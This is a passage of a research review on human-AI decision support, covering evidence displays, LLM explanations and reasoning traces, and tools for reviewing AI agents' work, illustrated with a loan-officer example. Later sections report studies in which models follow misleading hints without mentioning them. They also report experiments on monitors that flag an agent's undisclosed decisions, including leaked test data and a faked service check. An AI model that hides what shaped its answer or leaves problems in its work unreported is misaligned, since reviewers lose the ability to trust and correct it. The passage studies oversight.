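Users can sometimes work out the model's recommendation from the evidence. If all options start out equally likely, the model's prediction is the one with the highest total weight, so users can find it by adding up the bars. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, suggest that people can adjust the total by deciding for themselves how important each fact is. A doctor, for example, would ignore dense hair in a skin image, however heavily the model weighs it. This helps only if the user knows which facts to discount.

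The analyst's choices also affect the total. Adding the three weights assumes that the facts are independent among defaulters and among repayers. Suppose that, among applicants with two missed payments, 60% of defaulters and 60% of repayers have high debts. Once the officer knows about the missed payments, the debts add no evidence. The total falls to one point and the risk to 2/11, or 18%, below the bank's 20% cut-off. Neither version of the screen would show a recommendation, but the two would support different decisions.

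Grouping can also hide evidence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest combining inputs when there are too many to show separately. A "track record" bar that combined the missed payments with the years in business would show +1.00, hiding the fact that the years in business count in the baker's favour. Similarly, highlighting only the likely diagnoses implies that a doctor should ignore the others.

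### Experiments with evidence alone

Le and colleagues asked 302 laypeople to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
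|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score penalises confident wrong answers, and the group with evidence for all three prices did significantly better on it than the others. But all three groups did poorly. Someone who always gave 50% to a single price range would have scored 0.25.

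The first two rows are more encouraging. People who saw the prediction agreed with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 percentage points. For people who saw evidence for all three prices, the gap was 22 points, so they were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as well as less inclined to agree. Le and colleagues think the display made people aware of the model's uncertainty. This awareness can't easily explain the wider gap, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of certain and uncertain predictions among both the right and the wrong ones.

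In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. People shown evidence for all three prices used it more often than the other groups used theirs. For one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone with this display chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, and it misled people much as a wrong recommendation would have.

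*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people from a pool of 20 earned more than the median income. The model was right about 15 of the 20.

| Support | Brier score | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
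| Evidence on display | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative design scored lowest, though the differences in score were not statistically significant. Participants also took significantly longer with it than with a recommendation alone. Only 63% of the people who had the buttons opened both sides of the evidence for every case.

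This was a limited version of Miller's idea, with only two options and a single set of Shapley scores, which the software split into evidence for and against a high income. People could not compare competing explanations, as they could with three house prices. The model also did little better than people working alone, so no display could have helped them much.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied the kinds of error people make. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people with no AI, people with evidence alone and three groups who saw recommendations. People with evidence alone took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

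Equal accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence people demand. Suppose half the puzzles contain the theme. Someone who says yes to 69% of those and 31% of the others is right 69% of the time. Someone who says yes to 84% and 50% is right 67% of the time, but raises many more false alarms. Benk and Miller measure this threshold as:

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into its distance from 50% on a normal curve. The first person's threshold is 0 and the second's is about −0.5. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 without an explanation and by 0.34 with one, compared with when people worked alone. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

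People working alone had a very strict threshold, and the recommendations moved it closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is small given the uncertainty in both, so the experiment is weak evidence that hiding a bare recommendation keeps people's thresholds from shifting.

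### Helping before the decision

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), includes the earlier study of long sessions and describes other limits of recommendations. In an experiment with 200 people, explanations reduced overreliance in easy cases but helped less as cases became harder. Hiding the recommendation would not give people the knowledge they lack in hard cases either.

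Zhang then studied airline pilots, who sometimes have to divert to another airport because of bad weather or a medical emergency. Pilots prepare for this throughout a normal flight, and their main difficulty is gathering information from many sources. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots used one of four tools:

- a plain table of nearby airports
- recommendations once an emergency began
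- continuous hints about problems at each airport, such as a storm on the route
- both hints and recommendations

In one scenario, the AI's assessment made Hanover look best because it ignored heavy traffic there. Pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those who saw the plain table. Pilots who saw hints, with or without recommendations, chose it less often than the recommendation-only group but more often than the plain-table group. The AI's assessment seems to have made pilots more likely to choose the option it rated best, even when they saw no recommendation.

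Pilots who received only recommendations were no faster than those who received only hints, because they had to stop and review the recommendations. In another scenario, pilots with both tools decided faster, because the hints had helped them prepare a plan and the recommendation then confirmed it. These results are tentative because there were only roughly eight pilots per tool. They suggest that a bank should first help officers assemble the file, for instance by putting the form beside the bank statements, and make a recommendation only at the end.

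### Letting users edit the evidence

Evidence for each option is of little use if it is wrong. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that extracts evidence from raw information, retrieves hypotheses that could account for it, and scores each hypothesis from 0 to 1 for how well it fits. The user can change each of these steps. If no score reaches a set threshold, the user or the software looks for more evidence or hypotheses, and the process repeats.

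Their skin cancer prototype uses a model that first identifies features a dermatologist would recognise, such as streaks, and then bases its diagnosis on them. Doctors can correct a feature, mark a suspicious area or add a diagnosis from a list. In one example, correcting the evidence makes melanoma appear among the suggested diagnoses. The display uses different colours for evidence the doctor has confirmed and evidence nobody has checked.

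On the loan screen, an officer could correct the takings from £9,000 to £108,000 and see the case for default weaken. But an officer who had already decided to lend could delete unwelcome evidence until repayment scored highest. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists, so nobody knows which use would be more common. The house-price and income experiments don't settle this either, because their participants could not edit anything.

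### Pointing out what the user has left out

Software can also help people consider more without supplying any evidence. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built a conversational agent for big personal decisions. It sorts what people write into feelings and values, practical constraints, and past experience. It scores each category by adding the number of separate thoughts to the number of elaborations on them. Someone who writes four thoughts about how they feel about a new job and elaborates on them six times scores 10 for feelings and values. If they score 1 for past experience, the agent asks about that. In a test with 128 people, users rated this agent as better support for reflection than one that did not track these categories, but the study did not measure their decisions.

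Users may score low because they chose to focus on one side. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, therefore had the agent point out the imbalance, ask for the reason and let the user choose what to discuss next. They collected 232 such moments from 62 people. In 28% of them, users said they had focused on one side on purpose. Others mentioned emotions such as guilt, or their usual way of thinking, and 7% could not identify a reason. In 19 moments that looked much alike to the agent, users gave eight different kinds of reason.

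Users' choice of topic matched the one the agent would have made in only 45% of cases. When they continued the conversation, they moved away from the dominant category 74% of the time. The paper interprets this as a sign that people broadened their thinking, but with three categories, random choices would move away from the dominant one about 67% of the time. The study had no control group and did not measure the quality of decisions, which might take years to judge for a career change.

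A bank has an easier task because it knows what an officer should consider. Software could flag that the officer's notes never mention the hospital letter and prompt the officer to say whether that was intentional, without suggesting what the letter means for the loan.

### When the AI is much better than the user

The main objection to all these designs is that they withhold an answer that may be very good. The house-price experiment illustrates the possible loss of accuracy. Suppose the model were right 90% of the time and people agreed with right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before. With the recommendation, they would be right on at least 0.9 × 82% = 74% of houses. With evidence for all three prices, they would be right on at most 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 47% = 73%, assuming every rejected wrong prediction led to the right answer. Always following the model would make them right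 on 90%.

Time is a further cost, at about 20 extra seconds per case in the word puzzles.

Miller accepts much of this. He recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time for thought and that a person is accountable for. Recommendations may be better for quick, low-stakes decisions or decisions at scale. This is a reasonable limit, but high stakes alone don't justify withholding the model's answer. If the model is far more accurate than the person, and the person has no information that the model lacks, withholding its answer does more harm when mistakes are serious.

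An interface can also keep the recommendation and give people better ways to check it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian hospital team developing software to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Clinicians were not satisfied with technical explanations but came to trust the system when a simple graph let them compare its prediction with their own assessment. The trial covered nine infants, and clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so it shows what they found convincing but not whether the predictions would have improved their decisions.

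Withholding the recommendation is most justified when the user has evidence that the model lacks. In the earlier example of 100 loan files, the user had such evidence in the files with a letter from the applicant. A bank could show the recommendation at once for files without a letter and show the evidence first for the others.

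## Written explanations and reasoning traces from language models

Feature scores, similar cases and weights of evidence come from software that analyses a model or its data. A language model can instead write reasons for its own answer. Given the baker's file, it might answer "refuse" and add: "Yearly takings of £9,000 do not cover the rent of £12,000, and two recent missed payments suggest growing strain." This explanation is clear and plausible, but its first reason is false because £9,000 is one month's takings.

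A language model produces its answer and its reasons through the same process, so they tend to share mistakes. If it misreads a business's takings, for example, it may refuse a loan and cite the misread figure as the reason. Agreement between the answer and the reasons is therefore no evidence that either is right. The explanation also reads just as smoothly when the answer is wrong.

Users may see a reasoning trace, which the model generates before its answer, or a summary of that trace. They may also see a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes to justify an answer it already has. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries rather than the traces themselves.

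### Faithful text and useful text

Researchers can test whether a model's text is faithful by giving the model a misleading hint and checking whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, did this with 12 open-weight models, using hints such as a professor's opinion and a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

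| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answer did not mention the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The "trace only" share ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

These figures are rough. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long trace could easily contain by coincidence. Some of the wrong answers may also have been mistakes the model would have made without a hint. Results also depend heavily on the method of measurement. *Lie to Me* (2026) found overall faithfulness of 69.7% with one way of classifying traces and 82.6% with another.

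A reasoning trace can influence a model's answer even if it doesn't fully report what produced that answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that used items three models almost always included in their answers. When the researchers inserted hints into the traces, two of the models included the expected item less than 15% of the time.

Readers are also poor at identifying which parts of a trace mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from traces for simple maths problems and had the model regenerate the next sentence. They then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked which one, if removed, would change a later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem about a runner, the model's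 statement that each sprint was 60 metres depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" but not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the question.

Participants in that test had to reconstruct how the model worked. Fok and Weld argued that an explanation that misreports the model's workings can still help a reader check the answer. If the model really refused the baker because of her postcode, the paragraph about her takings is unfaithful, but it still gives the officer a figure to compare with the bank statements. An auditor checking whether the model penalises certain neighbourhoods would learn nothing from that paragraph and would need a faithful account.

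### Longer, surer and more persuasive text

People can take a model's uncertainty into account only if its text conveys it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants never saw.

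One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer is rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The explanations therefore failed to convey some of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons). The stated level of certainty also strongly affected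 their confidence.

To simulate a model whose wording reflects how confident it is, the researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, participants' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the answers participants gave themselves on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right on 39% of the same questions.

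*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation's style of argument affects people's decisions. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, a somewhat persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. Participants learned the right answer after each decision.

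The researchers expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03), but extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly increase reliance, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

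None of the explanations improved decisions, and the extremely persuasive ones made people slower to decide, even after the text had finished appearing on the screen. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 people did better than the AI, compared with 25 with neutral text and 18 or 19 with persuasive text. These differences could easily be due to chance. Neutral explanations also seem to make people accept more wrong predictions, so a bank can't make written explanations safe just by removing the persuasive language.

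### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants paid attention to explanations, looked for sources and became suspicious when the text contradicted itself. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. It presented its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

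| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

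The best display depends on how often the AI is right. In one experiment where the AI was right half the time, people did best with sources alone (about 53% correct). If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted its answers at the same rates, they would score about 69% with sources alone, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both.

Explanations also reduced people's interest in finding out more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it included one. This fits Weick's view that people stop looking once they have a plausible story.

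*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, and their accuracy was 28.97% higher with a model's explanations than without them. They may simply have accepted more right answers, which would fit the experiment with Theta.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and people did so in only 26% of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who choose to check may be more careful anyway, so the click may not account for the whole difference. Most people who opened a source in these cases still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

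A reader who clicks on a source can check whether the page exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether the claim supports the answer. The reader can't tell from the click whether the page is right, whether the model left out other pages that disagree, or whether the model used the page to reach its answer. In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the researchers later added links from a different product, Perplexity. The links could not have been a record of where the explanations came from, but they still helped people catch errors.

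*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users tend to trust text with references even when the references are irrelevant or made up. A link might therefore make a paragraph look well supported even if nobody opens it.

Readers can spot a contradiction in an explanation without consulting another source. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Even if the difference is real, most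 people still missed or ignored the contradictions. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight them.

### Showing the trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared several kinds of text on maths and science problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but would struggle to solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong.

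| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the gap between the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong ones was wider with every kind of text than with none, and it was as wide with the full trace as with the two-sided text. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided text made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided text did lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the larger differences could be partly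 chance.

The two-sided text also led people to accept fewer right answers than the trace did. If the model were right 95% of the time, and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, they would judge about 74% of answers correctly with the trace and 67% with the two-sided text. Counter-arguments make most sense where wrong answers are common or have serious consequences.

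Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and the trace 56.5%. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so it could not be a record of R1's reasoning. A bank that asked its officers which text best explained the model would risk choosing the least faithful one.

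A trace that users find unhelpful may still help them judge the answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly in the second case (66.7% versus 55.8%). The model may have produced more confusing traces on problems it got wrong. If so, a summary that tidies up the confusion could remove a sign that the answer is wrong.

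### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

The way a trace is organised might also affect what readers notice. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. The problems involved school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several documents, and logic. GPT-5 solved each one in every format, and the researchers kept only problems that it got right in all six. The formats were:

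- an answer with no requested reasoning
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- one of five attempts, chosen because its answer was the most common, with the level of agreement shown
- a plan followed by the solution
- a series of smaller problems, solved in order
- a general template applied to the problem

Each participant worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. For the first problem, they identified the important steps. For the second, they looked for errors in the traces, some of which were correct and some of which contained one mistake planted by the researchers, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. For the third, they rated how much they would rely on each trace and how easy it was to understand.

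| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Most common of five | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
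| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Almost half of the participants preferred traces formatted as a plan or as smaller problems, but participants found errors best with plain steps. The plan was the most popular format, yet participants using it located only 57.1% of the planted errors and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct traces. In every format, participants agreed only weakly on which step was key. About 40% noticed no change of approach in the plan format, even though that format marks the move from planning to solving.

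The plan got 13 votes for preferred format, and plain steps and smaller problems got 11 each. Lim and colleagues argue that participants misjudged which format helped them catch mistakes, because 16 chose smaller problems as best for critical evaluation even though that format had the most false alarms. But when asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 chose plain steps and nine chose smaller problems, so their impressions were partly right.

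The error results also come from few judgements. Each person looked for errors in only one trace per format, and some of those traces were correct. With 25 correct traces per format, false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would mean about two and five false alarms. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problem and template formats, so the 95.5% for plain steps comes entirely from arithmetic and logic. Participants also saw the same problem six times and could use a correct trace to find the mistake in a faulty one, which a loan officer who gets a single trace cannot do.

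The traces were short, averaging about four steps, and each faulty one contained a single planted mistake. A real misunderstanding often affects the whole trace. If the model wrongly starts from yearly takings of £9,000, every later calculation may be consistent with that figure, so no step will look wrong. Plain steps may also become harder to follow than a plan in traces several pages long, which this experiment could not test.

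Structure seems more useful when it makes each step easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 125 students and school maths problems. One group read the solution as plain text. The other groups saw the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a graph, with the problem and its main numbers alongside. Each number kept the same colour wherever it appeared.

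Students correctly judged 73.5% of solutions with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive displays. However, nine of each student's ten solutions contained an error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Students also found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text. This is better evidence, because greater suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

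These results are compatible with those of Lim and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to compare each number with the problem. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the plan and the template may have given readers more text to check without making any of it easier to check.

### What changes when models make fewer mistakes

In the experiments by Kim, Palod and their colleagues, the AI was wrong half the time, and Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now far out of date. Suppose a better model reduces the errors in 1,000 loan files from 100 to 10, and loan officers catch 30% of them in both cases. They then miss 7 errors instead of 70, but they have to read about 333 files for each error they catch, instead of 33. They may start to read less carefully. Even if they caught only one of the ten errors, though, the bank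 would still be much better off, with 9 missed errors instead of 70.

False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. If five traces in 100 are wrong and Lim and colleagues' rates apply, an officer reading plain steps would raise about seven false alarms and locate nearly all five errors. With smaller problems, the officer would locate about as many errors but raise 20 false alarms.

The remaining errors will probably also be harder to see. A better model is less likely to contradict itself about the population of Brazil, so readers will less often be able to spot errors through contradictions. Expressions of doubt will stay useful only if the model's internal confidence is still lower on the few answers it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

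Readers' tendency to accept an answer because it comes with plausible reasons should last longer, since it depends on the reader. It appeared in Bansal and colleagues' experiment even when human experts had written the explanations, so it isn't just a result of weak models writing bad explanations. Better models also won't give readers more time or make them more willing to open a source.

Evidence from outside the model should remain useful too. The officer can use the bank statements to catch the false claim about the baker's takings, whichever model writes the paragraph. But no document contains a figure for "growing strain", so the officer will still have to judge that phrase.

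## Reviewing the work of AI agents

A loan officer can check the claims in a model's paragraph about the baker against the file. A finished credit report from an agent is harder to check, because the officer didn't see the agent choose which documents to read, what to assume and how to fill gaps. The officer would have to redo the report to check every choice.

### Valid for the task, wrong for the user

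Suppose the officer asks an agent whether the baker can afford to repay £20,000. The officer doesn't specify a repayment period, so the agent assumes three years. Ignoring interest, that comes to £556 a month. The baker has £450 a month to spare, so the agent concludes that she can't afford the loan. The arithmetic is right and the assumption is reasonable. But the officer knows from a phone call that she wants five years, which would cost £333 a month.

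*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) calls an output task-valid if it satisfies the request as written, and user-valid if it also fits what this user knows and wants. In the paper's example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the price against the aquarium's website, finds that it matches and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the group the agent had assumed, so checking it against the website didn't reveal the mistake.

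A better agent would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it would still have no information about the phone call. It could prompt the officer for input, but a long report may involve dozens of such choices, and an officer who has to settle them all in advance saves little time.

Other choices have no single right answer even when everyone knows all the facts. The report's assessment of the bakery could be based on its average month or its worst one, depending on how cautious the bank wants to be. Error recovery rates don't apply to such choices.

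### Five ways to show an agent's work

| Display | In the credit report | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Every file opened and calculation made, in order | The line that sets the period to three years is one of hundreds |
| Summary linked to evidence | "Repayments exceed spare income", with links to the statements | The links support the sums but not the choice of three years |
| Approval prompt | "Allow the agent to request a credit check?" | The officer clicks "yes" out of habit, and the repayment period never triggers a prompt |
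| Decision card | "No repayment period given. Assumed: three years." | The software has to recognise which assumptions matter |
| Map of paths not taken | The result for three, four and five years, side by side | There is more to read, and an officer can pick the result they wanted |

Approval prompts are common because they stop an agent before it does something irreversible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving steps stop paying attention to what they approve. They suggest setting limits within which the agent can act freely, and having people review related changes in a finished batch. Both would reduce the number of prompts. But prompts usually concern actions, such as sending an email, so they may not catch the assumption that causes the baker's application to fail, which is a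 number in a formula.

### Watching an agent while it works

Some of these displays can appear during the run, when mistakes are easiest to correct. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. A single request often ran for several minutes, and nobody could predict how long it would take. Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that it was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's running record too dense to follow. One participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." Those who switched to other work lost track of what the agent was doing.

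The researchers built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It reads the agent's work in progress, lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, and suggests directions to explore. Users can discuss half-formed ideas there without the agent acting on them, and move an idea to the main chat when it is ready.

Sixteen people used agents to build a web app or generate a video, with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task while waiting and felt more involved. They also noticed decisions that their instructions had left open, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. The officer could discover the missing repayment period the same way, before the agent drafts a refusal letter based on it.

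Participants also reported a higher mental workload. They welcomed thinking more about their task, but they also spent effort working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the main chat, especially when it concerned something several steps ahead. These findings show that people were more engaged, but they don't show that people caught more bad decisions or ended up with better apps.

### Returning to a finished run

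Longer runs pose a different problem because the user comes back hours later. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single faulty line of code had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. Several had built their own tables and diagrams to keep track.

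Atlas organises a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each branch is a direction that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with the reason recorded. Users can also arrange the run's papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of which item led to which. They can trace any item back to the step that produced it.

To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers for two of their own questions each. An agent investigated each question for an average of 84 minutes. Participants reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a file viewer. An average run produced 170 items, 22 deferred options and six ruled-out ones. Participants had 20 minutes for each review, or about seven seconds per item, so they had to choose what to look at.

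| | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the agent decided and why (median rating) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of what it produced (median rating) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 (median) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

The ordinary workspace contained the same record of rejected directions, but as a long narration in the chat. Ratings therefore improved because of the arrangement rather than extra information, much as colour-coded numbers helped students find errors in maths solutions. Eight participants used the deferred and ruled-out branches as a list of things to try next.

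Unlike the maths experiment, this study measured only what participants reported. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether Atlas helps people verify results or do better research. Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment showed that high ratings are weak evidence of good decisions. Some participants also found Atlas no better for judging whether findings contradicted each other.

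Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. For one of them, the chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Most participants, however, stayed in the chat and never discovered the other views by themselves. Two looked for the criteria behind a decision and found only the decision. Where the tree does give reasons, a language model wrote them, and they may be no more faithful than the explanations in the previous section.

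Showing people decisions doesn't guarantee that they will make them independently. One interviewee, who had used an agent that sometimes listed options with reasons, estimated following its top recommendation 80% of the time.

### Finding the decisions that need a person

If an agent makes hundreds of choices, something has to pick the few that deserve a card. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can do this for software projects. They built three sets of 100 cases:

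- In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitoring model had to find behaviour that the documentation no longer covered.
- In SilentSwap, they changed what a program did in five places, and the model had to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace used real sessions in which a user eventually objected to something the agent had done. The model saw only the record before the objection and had to identify the decision.

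All 500 changes in SilentSwap passed the programs' existing tests. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers who oversee coding agents often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Sun and colleagues also proposed organising the evidence with fixed rules, without using a language model. The rules group each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and every entry keeps a pointer to its source. The monitoring model reads this organised version instead of the raw record. In FeedbackTrace, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the organised version, and the best score rose from 55% to 61%. The models did worse on longer records. In the longest third of sessions, three of the models averaged 42% with the raw record and 53% with the organised one.

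Even the best monitor therefore failed to point to any of the right evidence in about four sessions out of ten. FeedbackTrace may also make monitors look better than they are, because it includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. Monitors are most needed for the decisions that users miss.

The researchers also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one, examples meant for testing a model had leaked into its training data and inflated its score. In another, a test of whether an online service worked had only reused a saved response. Codex disclosed the problem in all five cases with the method and in none without it. Five selected cases can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work. The benchmark scored models rather than people, so it didn't test whether such warnings help reviewers make better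 decisions.

### One analysis or several

A decision card shows the assumption but not its effect on the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' maps of alternative paths also show what would have happened under other choices. Ten choices with two options each lead to 1,024 possible reports, so the researchers tested how many paths to show.

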